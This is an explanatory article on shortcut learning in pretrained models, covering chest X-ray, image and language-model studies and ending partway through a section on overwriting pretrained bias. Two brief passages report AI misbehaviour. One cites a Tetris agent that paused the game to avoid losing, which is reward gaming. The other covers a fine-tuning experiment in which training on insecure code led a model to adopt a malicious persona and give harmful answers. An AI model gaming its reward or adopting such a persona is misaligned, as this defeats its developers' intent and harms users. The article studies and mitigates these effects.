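# Can fine-tuning, interactive data collection or reinforcement learning repair shortcuts learned in pretraining?

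## What a shortcut is and what repairing one would mean

A shortcut is a decision rule that a machine-learning model learns in training and that does well on test data resembling the training data but badly on data that differ from it systematically. This standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. Developers now almost always start from a model already trained on a very large dataset, and they inherit its shortcuts. Whether further training can repair them is an open question.

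Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. A developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, on a broad dataset before training it for any particular task. Fine-tuning trains some or all of those weights further on a smaller dataset suited to the task. In online data collection, the developer gathers new training data in response to what the current model does, either by choosing which examples people should label next or by letting the model act and recording the result. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of a list of right answers. A reward function scores each output or action, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewards can also allow shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game, which kept it from losing.

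### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a model is trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and most of the pneumonia films in its training data come from one hospital, which stamps the corner of its films. The state of the lungs is the core feature, meaning the property that determines the right answer wherever the task is posed. The stamp is a spurious feature, because it predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A model that answers "pneumonia" only when the stamp is present, and otherwise answers "healthy", has learned a shortcut. Stamped films of healthy patients and unstamped films that show pneumonia are counterexamples, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them.

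Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a case close to this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on new films pooled from the same two institutions and 0.815 on films from a third, in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank films that all come from the same one. A rule that ignored the image and ranked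 films by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two institutions. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both (balanced data, in which the hospital carries no information about the diagnosis), the model scored 0.739 on new films from those institutions and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The large gain at the two training institutions did not carry over to Indiana, though the size of the fall there is uncertain because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases.

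Geirhos and colleagues slightly simplify the original finding when they describe a pneumonia model that could recognise hospitals by a metal token on the film. Technicians use the token to mark the patient's left or right side, but Zech and colleagues saw its influence in a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. Cropping out the token would have fixed very little, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence. The imbalance was also in the X-rays and not in ImageNet, so this shortcut arose in fine-tuning, which is a reason not to blame pretraining for every shortcut in a pretrained model.

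A model encodes a feature if the feature can be read from the model's internal activity, and relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the output. Researchers usually measure encoding by freezing the model and training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. Reliance is harder to measure. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, wrote that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes.

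In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six frozen pretrained models. They subtracted the part of each model's internal activity that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute, retrained the final classifier, and measured how much its AUC fell. Probes could read a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, yet subtracting it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but subtracting it lowered AUC by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 attributes. The subtraction removed only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still read sex from the remainder at 0.97, so the finding applies only to linear use. Even so, it shows that a high encoding score is weak evidence of a shortcut.

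### Predictivity and availability

Training data does not mark which predictive feature is the core one. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. An ordinary test set, with the same placement as the training set, could not have exposed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues also argued that larger datasets still allow shortcuts, because they contain systematic biases too.

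Which feature a network relies on depends on each feature's predictivity and availability. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) sets out to separate the two. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the answer in the training data. A stamp that agrees with the diagnosis on 90% of films has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A large or repeated feature is more available than a small one, and a feature that a network can read off directly is more available than one that takes several layers of computation to recover. A metal token on a dark film is presumably much more available than a faint haze in one lung.

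Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and scaling independently, using synthetic inputs of 100 numbers that each mixed a core feature with a spurious one. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. They compared each network's reliance on the spurious feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier and called the excess "shortcut bias". When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scaling. With enough scaling, they could rely more on the spurious feature even though it was less predictive. When the spurious feature had a predictivity of 0.85 and was scaled 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew with the depth of the network. Linear models showed little bias.

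They also derived a condition for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear building block. The network's output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the feature's scaling and *μ* is half the distance between its average values in the two classes. Predictivity rises with *μ*. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to *μ* of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the output becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scaling is about 1.24 times that of the other. A linear network does not have this bias. The proof needs several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

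The same pattern appeared in photographs, though these 2023 experiments used small networks. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds set against land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive throughout. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they disagreed. Both changes were far larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the lost accuracy.

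Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks, given two equally predictive features, typically favoured the one that was easier to decode from the network before training. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, so if this result carries over, a spurious feature that pretraining has made easy to decode starts with an advantage. Fine-tuning data that only make the feature less predictive may then not be enough to stop the model from relying on it.

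### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Suppose the stamp agrees with the diagnosis on 900 of 1,000 X-rays and disagrees on the other 100. A model is right on 95% of the 900 and 30% of the 100. It gets 855 + 30 = 885 X-rays right, so its overall accuracy is 88.5%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 30%, worse than a coin toss.

Ranking models by overall accuracy can put them in the wrong order. A rule that uses only the stamp scores 90% overall, higher than the model above, but 0% on the counterexamples. A model that ignores the stamp and gets 85% of both groups right ranks last of the three, even though it is the best one to use at a new hospital.

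Strictly, a group is one combination of an answer and a value of the spurious feature, so there are four groups here. Pooling the two groups of counterexamples can hide a failure. Suppose the 100 films consist of 50 stamped films of healthy patients, which the model gets right half the time, and 50 unstamped films of pneumonia patients, which it gets right 10% of the time. The pooled accuracy is still 30%, but the worst-group accuracy is 10%, and the errors in that group are missed cases of pneumonia. Estimates from small groups are also noisy. An accuracy of 30% on 100 films is compatible with a true rate of roughly 20% to 40%. Computing worst-group accuracy also requires knowing what the spurious feature is and which films have it.

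### Three standards of repair

A claim that someone has repaired a shortcut can mean three different things. In rising order of what they demand:

1. The model gives right answers on known counterexamples, such as stamped films of healthy patients.
2. The model gives right answers in new settings, such as a hospital that supplied none of the training data.
3. No shortcut is left inside the model.

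Much of the disagreement about whether fine-tuning repairs shortcuts comes from researchers applying different standards. One study may report a large gain in worst-group accuracy while another finds that the gain disappears at a new site or that a probe can still detect the spurious feature, and all of these findings can be true of the same model.

Known counterexamples are the easiest to test, but the result depends on which ones the tester picks. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) studied language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words, which fails on "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". The language model RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of such counterexamples when they came from the same dataset as its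 fine-tuning data, but on only 56.2% when they came from a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also contained grammar that was rare in the fine-tuning data, so part of the gap may be due to unfamiliar sentences rather than the shortcut.

Success on familiar data is also a poor guide to success in new settings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from one Boston source, many of them with methods meant to correct shortcuts based on age, race or sex. They measured the gap between patient groups in how often a model missed disease. Several methods closed most of the gap on the original data. However, in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models with a smaller gap in Boston tended to have a larger gap elsewhere, and in three more the two gaps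 were only weakly correlated. Overall diagnostic performance carried over well, so checking it alone would not have revealed the larger gaps.

The demand that no shortcut remain inside the model is the hardest one to state precisely, and meeting it is harder still. Further training may remove a shortcut or only suppress it, so that it stays in the model without showing in the outputs tested. Probes are an incomplete check because they detect the spurious feature, not the rule that uses it. The evidence on whether encoding less of that feature helps is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the models that encoded least about a patient's age, race or sex gave smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. But when Kim and colleagues subtracted race from frozen models, the gap in AUC between racial groups fell only from 0.071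 to 0.070. Yang and colleagues changed the training, while Kim and colleagues edited trained models, and neither study settles what fine-tuning would do.

Some features shouldn't be erased. Joshi and colleagues distinguish features that are irrelevant to the answer, like the stamp, from features that are necessary for it but not sufficient. The word "not" doesn't settle whether two sentences contradict each other, but a model has to take it into account. They tested both kinds of feature after fine-tuning on balanced data. An irrelevant punctuation mark became much harder to read from the model's internal activity, though a probe still detected it 97.7% of the time. Word overlap, which is necessary, stayed as readable as before. When they then removed word overlap from the internal activity, accuracy fell sharply on the counterexamples that the repair was meant to help.

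## Finding out whether pretraining caused the shortcut

The hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in their pneumonia model came from the X-rays they fine-tuned it on, not from its ImageNet pretraining. Anyone repairing a shortcut needs to know which stage of training produced it. A shortcut from pretraining may also affect other models built on the same weights, and a different pretrained model may not have it. When the shortcut comes from the fine-tuning data, switching pretrained models will probably achieve little, and the developer has to change that data.

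### The attribution test

Suppose a clinic downloads an X-ray model whose pretraining data may have included the stamped films. It fine-tunes the model on its own films, none of which carries a stamp, and wants to know whether the model follows the stamp anyway, and why. A controlled test takes four steps:

1. Choose a cue that the tester can add or remove without changing the right answer, such as the stamp.
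2. Train three copies of the same architecture on the same target data. One starts from random weights, one from the suspect pretrained weights, and one from weights pretrained on data without the correlation.
3. Run each copy on the same test inputs twice, with the cue and without it.
4. Compare how often the predictions change.

For the last step, some of the experiments in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) use the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong once the tester adds the cue. This is Pr[*C*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y* | *C*(*x*) = *y*], where *C* is the classifier, *T* adds the cue, *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 unstamped films, and a stamp makes it wrong on 198 of those 900, the rate is 22%. The clinic should compute the rate separately for each diagnosis, because a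 stamp that pushes the model towards "pneumonia" can't cause an error on a film that shows pneumonia.

The copy trained from random weights is the baseline, because a stamp may cover part of a lung, and any model would then make a few more mistakes. The table gives four possible outcomes with invented percentages.

| Random weights | Suspect pretrained weights | Pretrained without the correlation | Likely source of the shortcut |
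|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 3% | The correlation in the pretraining data |
| 2% | 22% | 21% | Pretraining, but not that correlation |
| 22% | 22% | 22% | The target data |
| 22% | 5% | 5% | The target data, with pretraining weakening the shortcut |

The case in the second row is why the clinic needs a copy pretrained without the correlation. Pretraining changes far more in a network than its response to one cue, and a network that has learned to detect many kinds of shapes may react to a stamp even if the stamp was never correlated with a label in pretraining. Without that copy, the clinic can tell that pretraining made the model sensitive to the stamp, but not whether the correlation did. This copy is the hardest to obtain, because someone has to remove the correlation from the pretraining data and repeat the pretraining. Salman and colleagues could train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet in about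 an hour on a single graphics processor, but hardly anyone outside a large language model's developer could afford to repeat its pretraining.

The test also needs a named cue. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, find candidates by running an object detector over the fine-tuning images. For each class, they rank the detected objects by how much more accurate the model is on images with the object than on images without it. A person then has to judge the list, because a large difference can also come from a legitimate feature. A model may do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, for instance, though it is reasonable to associate yellow with taxis.

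### Tennis balls and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues applied the comparison to two cues that occur naturally in ImageNet, which has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences. They first confirmed that overlaying a yellow circle on ImageNet images shifted an ImageNet model's predictions towards "tennis ball", and that overlaying a chain-like pattern shifted them towards "chainlink fence".

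They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Neither object is among the ten, so the new labels don't reward detecting either one. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and overlaid the same two cues on the test images. The pretrained model's predictions were concentrated in one class, while those of the model trained from scratch stayed spread almost evenly over the ten. The difference appeared whether they fine-tuned only the last layer or all the weights. The fine-tuned model no longer had a "tennis ball" class, but the yellow circle still pushed its predictions towards one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

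A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It computes a score *w* · *x* from an input *x* and its weights *w*. When it trains on an example *x*ᵢ with the answer *y*ᵢ (0 or 1), the gradient is

(σ(*w* · *x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ,

where σ squashes the score into a probability. The expression in brackets is a single number, so each example can only move the weights along its own direction. If the cue points in a direction *v* at right angles to every target example, then *w* · *v* never changes, however long the training lasts. Take images of three pixels, and suppose that the third pixel is always 0 in the target data. If pretraining left a weight of 5 on that pixel, the weight is still 5 after fine-tuning, and setting the pixel to 1 raises the score by 5. A classifier that started with a weight near 0 there would barely react. Deep networks don't follow this exactly, because their layers share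 weights across features, but the example explains why fine-tuning on data that lack a cue may do nothing about it.

The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that ImageNet pretraining made the classifiers sensitive to the cues. It's weaker evidence that the correlations with the two ImageNet labels were responsible, because Salman and colleagues did not pretrain a model without those correlations. They did make that comparison for cues they planted or amplified themselves, and there the correlation mattered. The spread of predictions over classes is also a coarse measure, because the totals would not change if a cue switched 500 predictions from cat to dog and 500 from dog to cat. The problem may also be smaller in other architectures than in the ResNet-18, since the others they tried were less sensitive to a planted cue after full fine-tuning.

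### When pretraining leaves a shortcut unchanged or weakens it

Researchers who can't train a large model from scratch can still test it before any fine-tuning. A fault present at that stage can't have come from the target data. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and on the language models Llama-2 and Pythia. They used zero-shot classification, in which a model picks an answer from a written prompt without seeing labelled examples of the task.

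Worst-group accuracy was well below average accuracy. On the Waterbirds photographs, the gap for a large CLIP model was 32 percentage points. The gap for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was 25 points on CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments and the spurious feature is the group of people mentioned. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words as the spurious feature, the gap was 7 points. Ordinary training on each task's own biased data produces similar gaps, so Setlur and colleagues inferred that pretraining datasets often contain similar correlations.

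Setlur and colleagues compared Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and three CLIP models on Waterbirds, and found that the gap stayed the same or widened as the models grew. The larger models identified the spurious feature better, but they also encoded the core feature better. When Setlur and colleagues trained a final classifier on labelled data to raise worst-group accuracy, the larger CLIP models scored higher. The models therefore contained the information needed for a better answer, but prompting them didn't produce that answer.

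They offer a theoretical explanation for models like CLIP, based on a simplified version of the training in which the image-caption pairs contain the spurious correlation. The image features put more weight on the spurious feature than on the core one, and the text features for the two become almost identical. For example, the model represents the prompt "waterbird" almost the same way as "water". Under these assumptions, the model does worse than random guessing on examples where the two features are uncorrelated, even with unlimited pretraining data, because more data from the same distribution contains the same correlation.

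However, a gap between groups doesn't directly measure reliance on the cues, because birds on unusual backgrounds may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Setlur and colleagues didn't add or remove the cues. The models also date from 2021 to 2023, so the trend may not hold for 2026 models.

The result also depends on the cue. Vision models trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, commonly learn a correlation between gender and hair colour. Yang, Nushi and colleagues report that CLIP had not learned it, which is consistent with the small gap of 3.5 points that Setlur and colleagues measured for CLIP on CelebA. But they found that CLIP did use babies to recognise pacifiers. In one example, it mistook a pacifier for a bottle in a picture without a baby. Yang, Nushi and colleagues attribute this to babies and pacifiers often appearing together in ImageNet. However, CLIP learned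 from captioned images, so ImageNet is only a stand-in for training data that they did not examine. A tester has to check for each shortcut separately, because a pretrained model can have one familiar shortcut and lack another.

Pretraining can even protect a model from a shortcut in its fine-tuning data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on data in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. The model depended on colour when it started from random weights, but depended more on the animal when it started from ImageNet weights.

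Lim and colleagues also measured availability, using the formula

*A* = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖),

where *g* lists the labels that a rule would assign to the training images. Each entry of the matrix *K* records how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. *A* is high when steps on images with the same label reinforce each other, so that the network picks up the rule quickly. In the network without pretraining, the shortcut labels were more available than the true labels early and late in training. In the pretrained network they were always less available. This agrees with the finding of Hermann and colleagues that availability affects which feature a network relies on.

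ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, as Lim and colleagues point out, so this was a favourable case. But familiar subject matter doesn't always prevent a shortcut. ImageNet also contains many birds, yet after fine-tuning on the biased Waterbirds data, their pretrained ResNet-18 recognised 92.7% of waterbirds on water and only 47.2% of waterbirds on land.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) offers the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data but does not address other failures, such as those caused by biases in the data. The paper derives this rule from logistic regression and tests it on synthetic and natural changes in the data. The three-pixel example suggests why the rule should hold. Fine-tuning does not change the weights on pixels that never vary in the target data, so the model keeps its pretrained weights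 there, whether they help or hurt. On pixels that do vary, fine-tuning eventually overrides the starting weights, so pretraining does not stop a biased dataset from producing a biased model.

The dogs and cats case looks like an exception, since the bias was in the fine-tuning data and pretraining still reduced it. This is probably because a deep network can fit the same training set in several ways, and its starting weights influence which one it finds. The rule of thumb is still the safer default, so a developer with biased fine-tuning data shouldn't count on a better pretrained model to correct the bias.

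### Shortcuts that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can also create a shortcut that the pretrained model didn't have. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a dataset of short clips showing simple actions, such as covering or uncovering an object. They asked the pretrained model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options each time, and discarded the questions it answered correctly every time. This left questions that the pretrained model couldn't reliably answer without the video.

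They then fine-tuned the model on up to 57,000 of these questions. Its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video, but also from 19.3% to 49.8% without it. The model had learned to answer many questions from the wording alone, using some regularity that the filter had missed. Reshuffling the options during training made almost no difference, so the regularity wasn't in the order of the options. The effect was present after one pass through the data and with only 1,000 questions, and it appeared in all seven models that Shin and colleagues tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

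On Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and questions, accuracy with the video was 61.1% both before and after fine-tuning, while accuracy without the video rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. A test that measured only accuracy with the video would have shown no change, although the model now depended more on the text. Part of this rise may be an artefact of the filter, which removes questions that the original model can answer from the text. This pushes the original model's score below chance, so a model that merely guessed differently would score higher. The filter can't explain the 49.8% on the original dataset, which is far above chance. Fine-tuning did improve accuracy with the video on four of five other benchmarks.

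The gain didn't have to come with the shortcut, either. When Shin and colleagues limited fine-tuning to certain directions in the model's weights, the model reached 89.2% accuracy with the video, and its accuracy without the video rose by only 6.0 points.

A biased dataset doesn't always do this much harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in the fine-tuning data for three Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in a pair, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on answers individually marked good or bad. The planted pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples, and the test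 questions came from a wider range than the training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, at 10% and then at 90%.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: the right answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Document questions: the answer is always late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
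| Document questions: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Arithmetic: right answers contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

The large falls in accuracy came from data that hardly ever showed the model a normal answer or an answer in its normal position. Unnecessary dates and words barely affected accuracy, but this doesn't prove the models ignored them, because an answer with such a date can still be correct. Shuieh and colleagues describe DPO and KTO as relatively robust in arithmetic, but most of their advantage over SFT was already present at 10% contamination. Because even this milder condition contained the pattern, the comparison measures only the effect of increasing contamination.

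Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give a causal account of how such patterns get into a dataset. The purpose or procedure behind the data shapes both the task and the incidental traits of the examples. Their main illustration is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The examples had come from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Every example therefore taught both the code and the malicious persona, and nothing in the data separated them.

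They write the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a sum over the personas *p* that the model might adopt:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σₚ P(*y* | *x*, *p*) P(*p* | *x*).

Fine-tuning raises P(*p* | *x*) for the malicious persona on every prompt, not only on requests for code. Suppose that persona gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and the others never do. If its probability on an unrelated question rises from 0.1% to 20%, the rate of harmful answers rises from about 0.1% to 18%.

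The equation would be true of any model, so the evidence comes from a second experiment by Betley and colleagues, who kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material. The model then gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions. Since the code was the same, the difference came from the framing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues add their own intervention, GRASP, which stops fine-tuning from strengthening the model's dependence on the unwanted trait. In a model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the model's gain on the coding task.

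On this account, both stages contributed. Pretraining on text by all kinds of people left the model able to adopt a malicious persona, and the fine-tuning data made it do so where it hadn't before. In the previous section's terms, the model encoded the persona during pretraining and came to rely on it during fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore leave the persona in the model, since other tasks may use it legitimately, and block only the new reliance on it.

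### Models with undisclosed pretraining data

Outsiders can't run the full attribution test on most commercial models. They can't train the architecture from random weights if they don't know what it is, and they can't check the pretraining data for a correlation, or remove it, if they don't have the data. Salman and colleagues warn that even publicly available pretrained models are likely to contain undocumented biases, and that companies often train the larger ones on proprietary data.

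Access to the pretraining data matters more for some cues than for others. A researcher can guess that most pacifiers in a collection of photographs appear near babies. Correlations between a sentence's grammar and its topic, which *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies, are much harder to guess. To trace one to pretraining, a researcher would have to search the training text for sentence patterns concentrated in one field, which is possible only if the developer has released the text.

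A customer who can fine-tune a closed model can still test it before and after fine-tuning, on the same inputs with and without the cue. If the cue changes more predictions after fine-tuning, the customer's own data are the likely cause. If the model already followed the cue before then, the shortcut came with the model, but the customer can't tell whether it arose in pretraining or in the vendor's fine-tuning before release.

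## Choosing fine-tuning data that contradict the shortcut

A developer who has traced a shortcut to pretraining has to decide what to fine-tune the model on. Suppose the clinic can choose between three sets of X-rays, each with as many pneumonia films as healthy ones:

- In biased data, the stamp still predicts the answer. For example, 90% of the pneumonia films carry it, but only 10% of the healthy films do.
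- In cue-free data, no film carries a stamp.
- In balanced data, half of the films in each diagnosis carry a stamp, so the stamp gives no information about the diagnosis.

The clinic can easily make cue-free data by cropping out the stamps or discarding the stamped films. Training on these data does not teach a new model to use the stamp, but it also does not correct a model that already uses it. The data contain no stamped films of healthy patients, so training never penalises the model for answering "pneumonia" whenever a stamp is present.

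### What a linear model does with each kind of data

As the three-pixel example showed, fine-tuning never changes a linear model's weight on a cue that is absent from the data. Salman and colleagues describe this using the span of the fine-tuning inputs, the set of all sums of their multiples. Fine-tuning can only change the weights by a vector in that span, and this holds for squared loss too.

If each input consists of *d* numbers, fine-tuning a linear model on *n* inputs leaves its weights unchanged in at least *d* − *n* independent directions, which are at right angles to the span of the inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a linear model fine-tuned on 1,000 of these images keeps its pretrained weights in at least 149,528 directions.

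Balanced data do change the weight on the cue, and a model with two inputs shows how fast. Let the core feature *c* be +1 on pneumonia films and −1 on healthy ones, and let the right answer *y* equal *c*. The cue *s* is 0 on most films. On a fraction *p* of them it is +1 or −1 at random, as if there were two kinds of stamp and neither had anything to do with the diagnosis. The model's output is *w*_c *c* + *w*_s *s*, and the loss is half the squared error. Averaged over the data, the gradient for the cue's weight is

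*w*_c⟨*cs*⟩ + *w*_s⟨*s*²⟩ − ⟨*ys*⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for averages. Because the cue's sign is random, ⟨*cs*⟩ and ⟨*ys*⟩ are both 0. The average of *s*² is *p*. The gradient is therefore *p* *w*_s, and a step of size *h* multiplies the cue's weight by (1 − *hp*). With *h* = 0.1, this gives:

| Share of films with the cue (*p*) | Factor per step | Steps to halve the cue's weight |
|---|---|---|
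| 1 | 0.9 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | about 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | about 138 |
| 0 | 1 | never |

A few films with the cue are enough to remove the shortcut eventually, but if the cue is ten times rarer, removal takes about ten times as long. The average loss can also be low while the shortcut remains, because the cue contributes only ½*p* *w*_s² to it. At *p* = 0.05, a shortcut weight of 1 adds just 0.025.

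Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the weight on a cue absent from the fine-tuning data. But the shrinkage is very slow. At a decay setting of 0.0005, which Salman and colleagues used to pretrain their ImageNet models, and a step size of 0.1, decay takes almost 14,000 steps to halve a weight.

With biased data, the speed of the repair depends on how reliable the cue is. Suppose every film has the cue and its sign agrees with the answer on a share *q* of them. A model that starts with only the shortcut (*w*_c = 0 and *w*_s = 1) has to shift weight from the cue to the core feature. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 2*h*(1 − *q*). With *h* = 0.1, the distance halves in about 34 steps if the cue agrees on 90% of the films and in about 346 steps if it agrees on 99%. If the cue agrees on all of them, the shortcut makes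 no errors in training and the model never changes.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the model can read the core feature perfectly. If the core feature and the cue each agree with the answer on 90% of films, and their errors are independent, the best linear fit gives each a weight of about 0.49. Longer training on the same data won't lower the cue's weight, because relying partly on the cue reduces the error on those data. With balanced data, the best weight for the cue is 0.

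### Planted squares, dogs and faces

Salman and colleagues tested cue-free and balanced data on deep networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, kept the labels correct, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then fine-tuned it on other image datasets without the square. Adding the square to test images turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it did for a model pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

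This happened across a range of target datasets when they retrained only the last layer and, to a lesser degree, when they fine-tuned all the weights. Cue-free data therefore failed to remove the shortcut, as the linear argument predicts. The shortcut carried over even when only a small share of the pretraining images had the square, and adding the square to more of them had no clear effect on the fine-tuned model. So a developer can't assume that a cue that was rare in pretraining is harmless.

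Next, they balanced the target data by randomly adding the square to images of every class. Full fine-tuning on these data removed the shortcut, but last-layer retraining did not remove it completely.

A yellow square in the corner is an easy cue to unlearn, since it has nothing to do with the rest of the image. Salman and colleagues also tested a more natural cue, the presence of people, using COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They selected pretraining images in which dogs appeared with people but cats did not, then fine-tuned the model on 485 cats and 485 dogs without people. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to people, whether they trained only the last layer or all the weights. The comparison model, pretrained on images without people, also reacted to them slightly before fine-tuning, and they suspect that other objects in the photographs were responsible.

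Their third experiment raises the most doubt about relying on balanced data. The task was to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, and the cue was gender. They pretrained one model on a biased set of 4,000 young women, 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, and another on 2,500 of each. They then fine-tuned both models on 10,000 new faces in three mixtures: women only, 80% women, and half women and half men. In every mixture, half of the women and half of any men were old, so gender did not predict age.

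In all three mixtures, the model with the biased pretraining remained more sensitive to gender than the comparison model, after both full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining. This is easy to explain for the women-only mixture, which never showed the model a man, but harder for the other two. Every face has a gender, so the linear calculation with *p* = 1 applies, and the cue's weight should halve every few steps. The model trained for about 200 steps (20 passes over 10,000 images in batches of 1,024), which should have been more than enough.

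One possible explanation is that gender is not a separate input to the network, whereas the square nearly is. Pretraining on many old men may have produced features that mix signs of age with signs of being male. These features still help the model judge age, so fine-tuning puts only weak pressure on the model to separate the two. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How much data it takes to overwrite a bias

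Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights to tell men from women in CelebA, so that gender would be the feature it detected most easily. They trained three control models on hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes.

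They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, or how often a model reports an attribute in faces that lack it. Starting from the gender model produced no more bias than starting from the most biased control for seven of the 11 attributes, but it produced more for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

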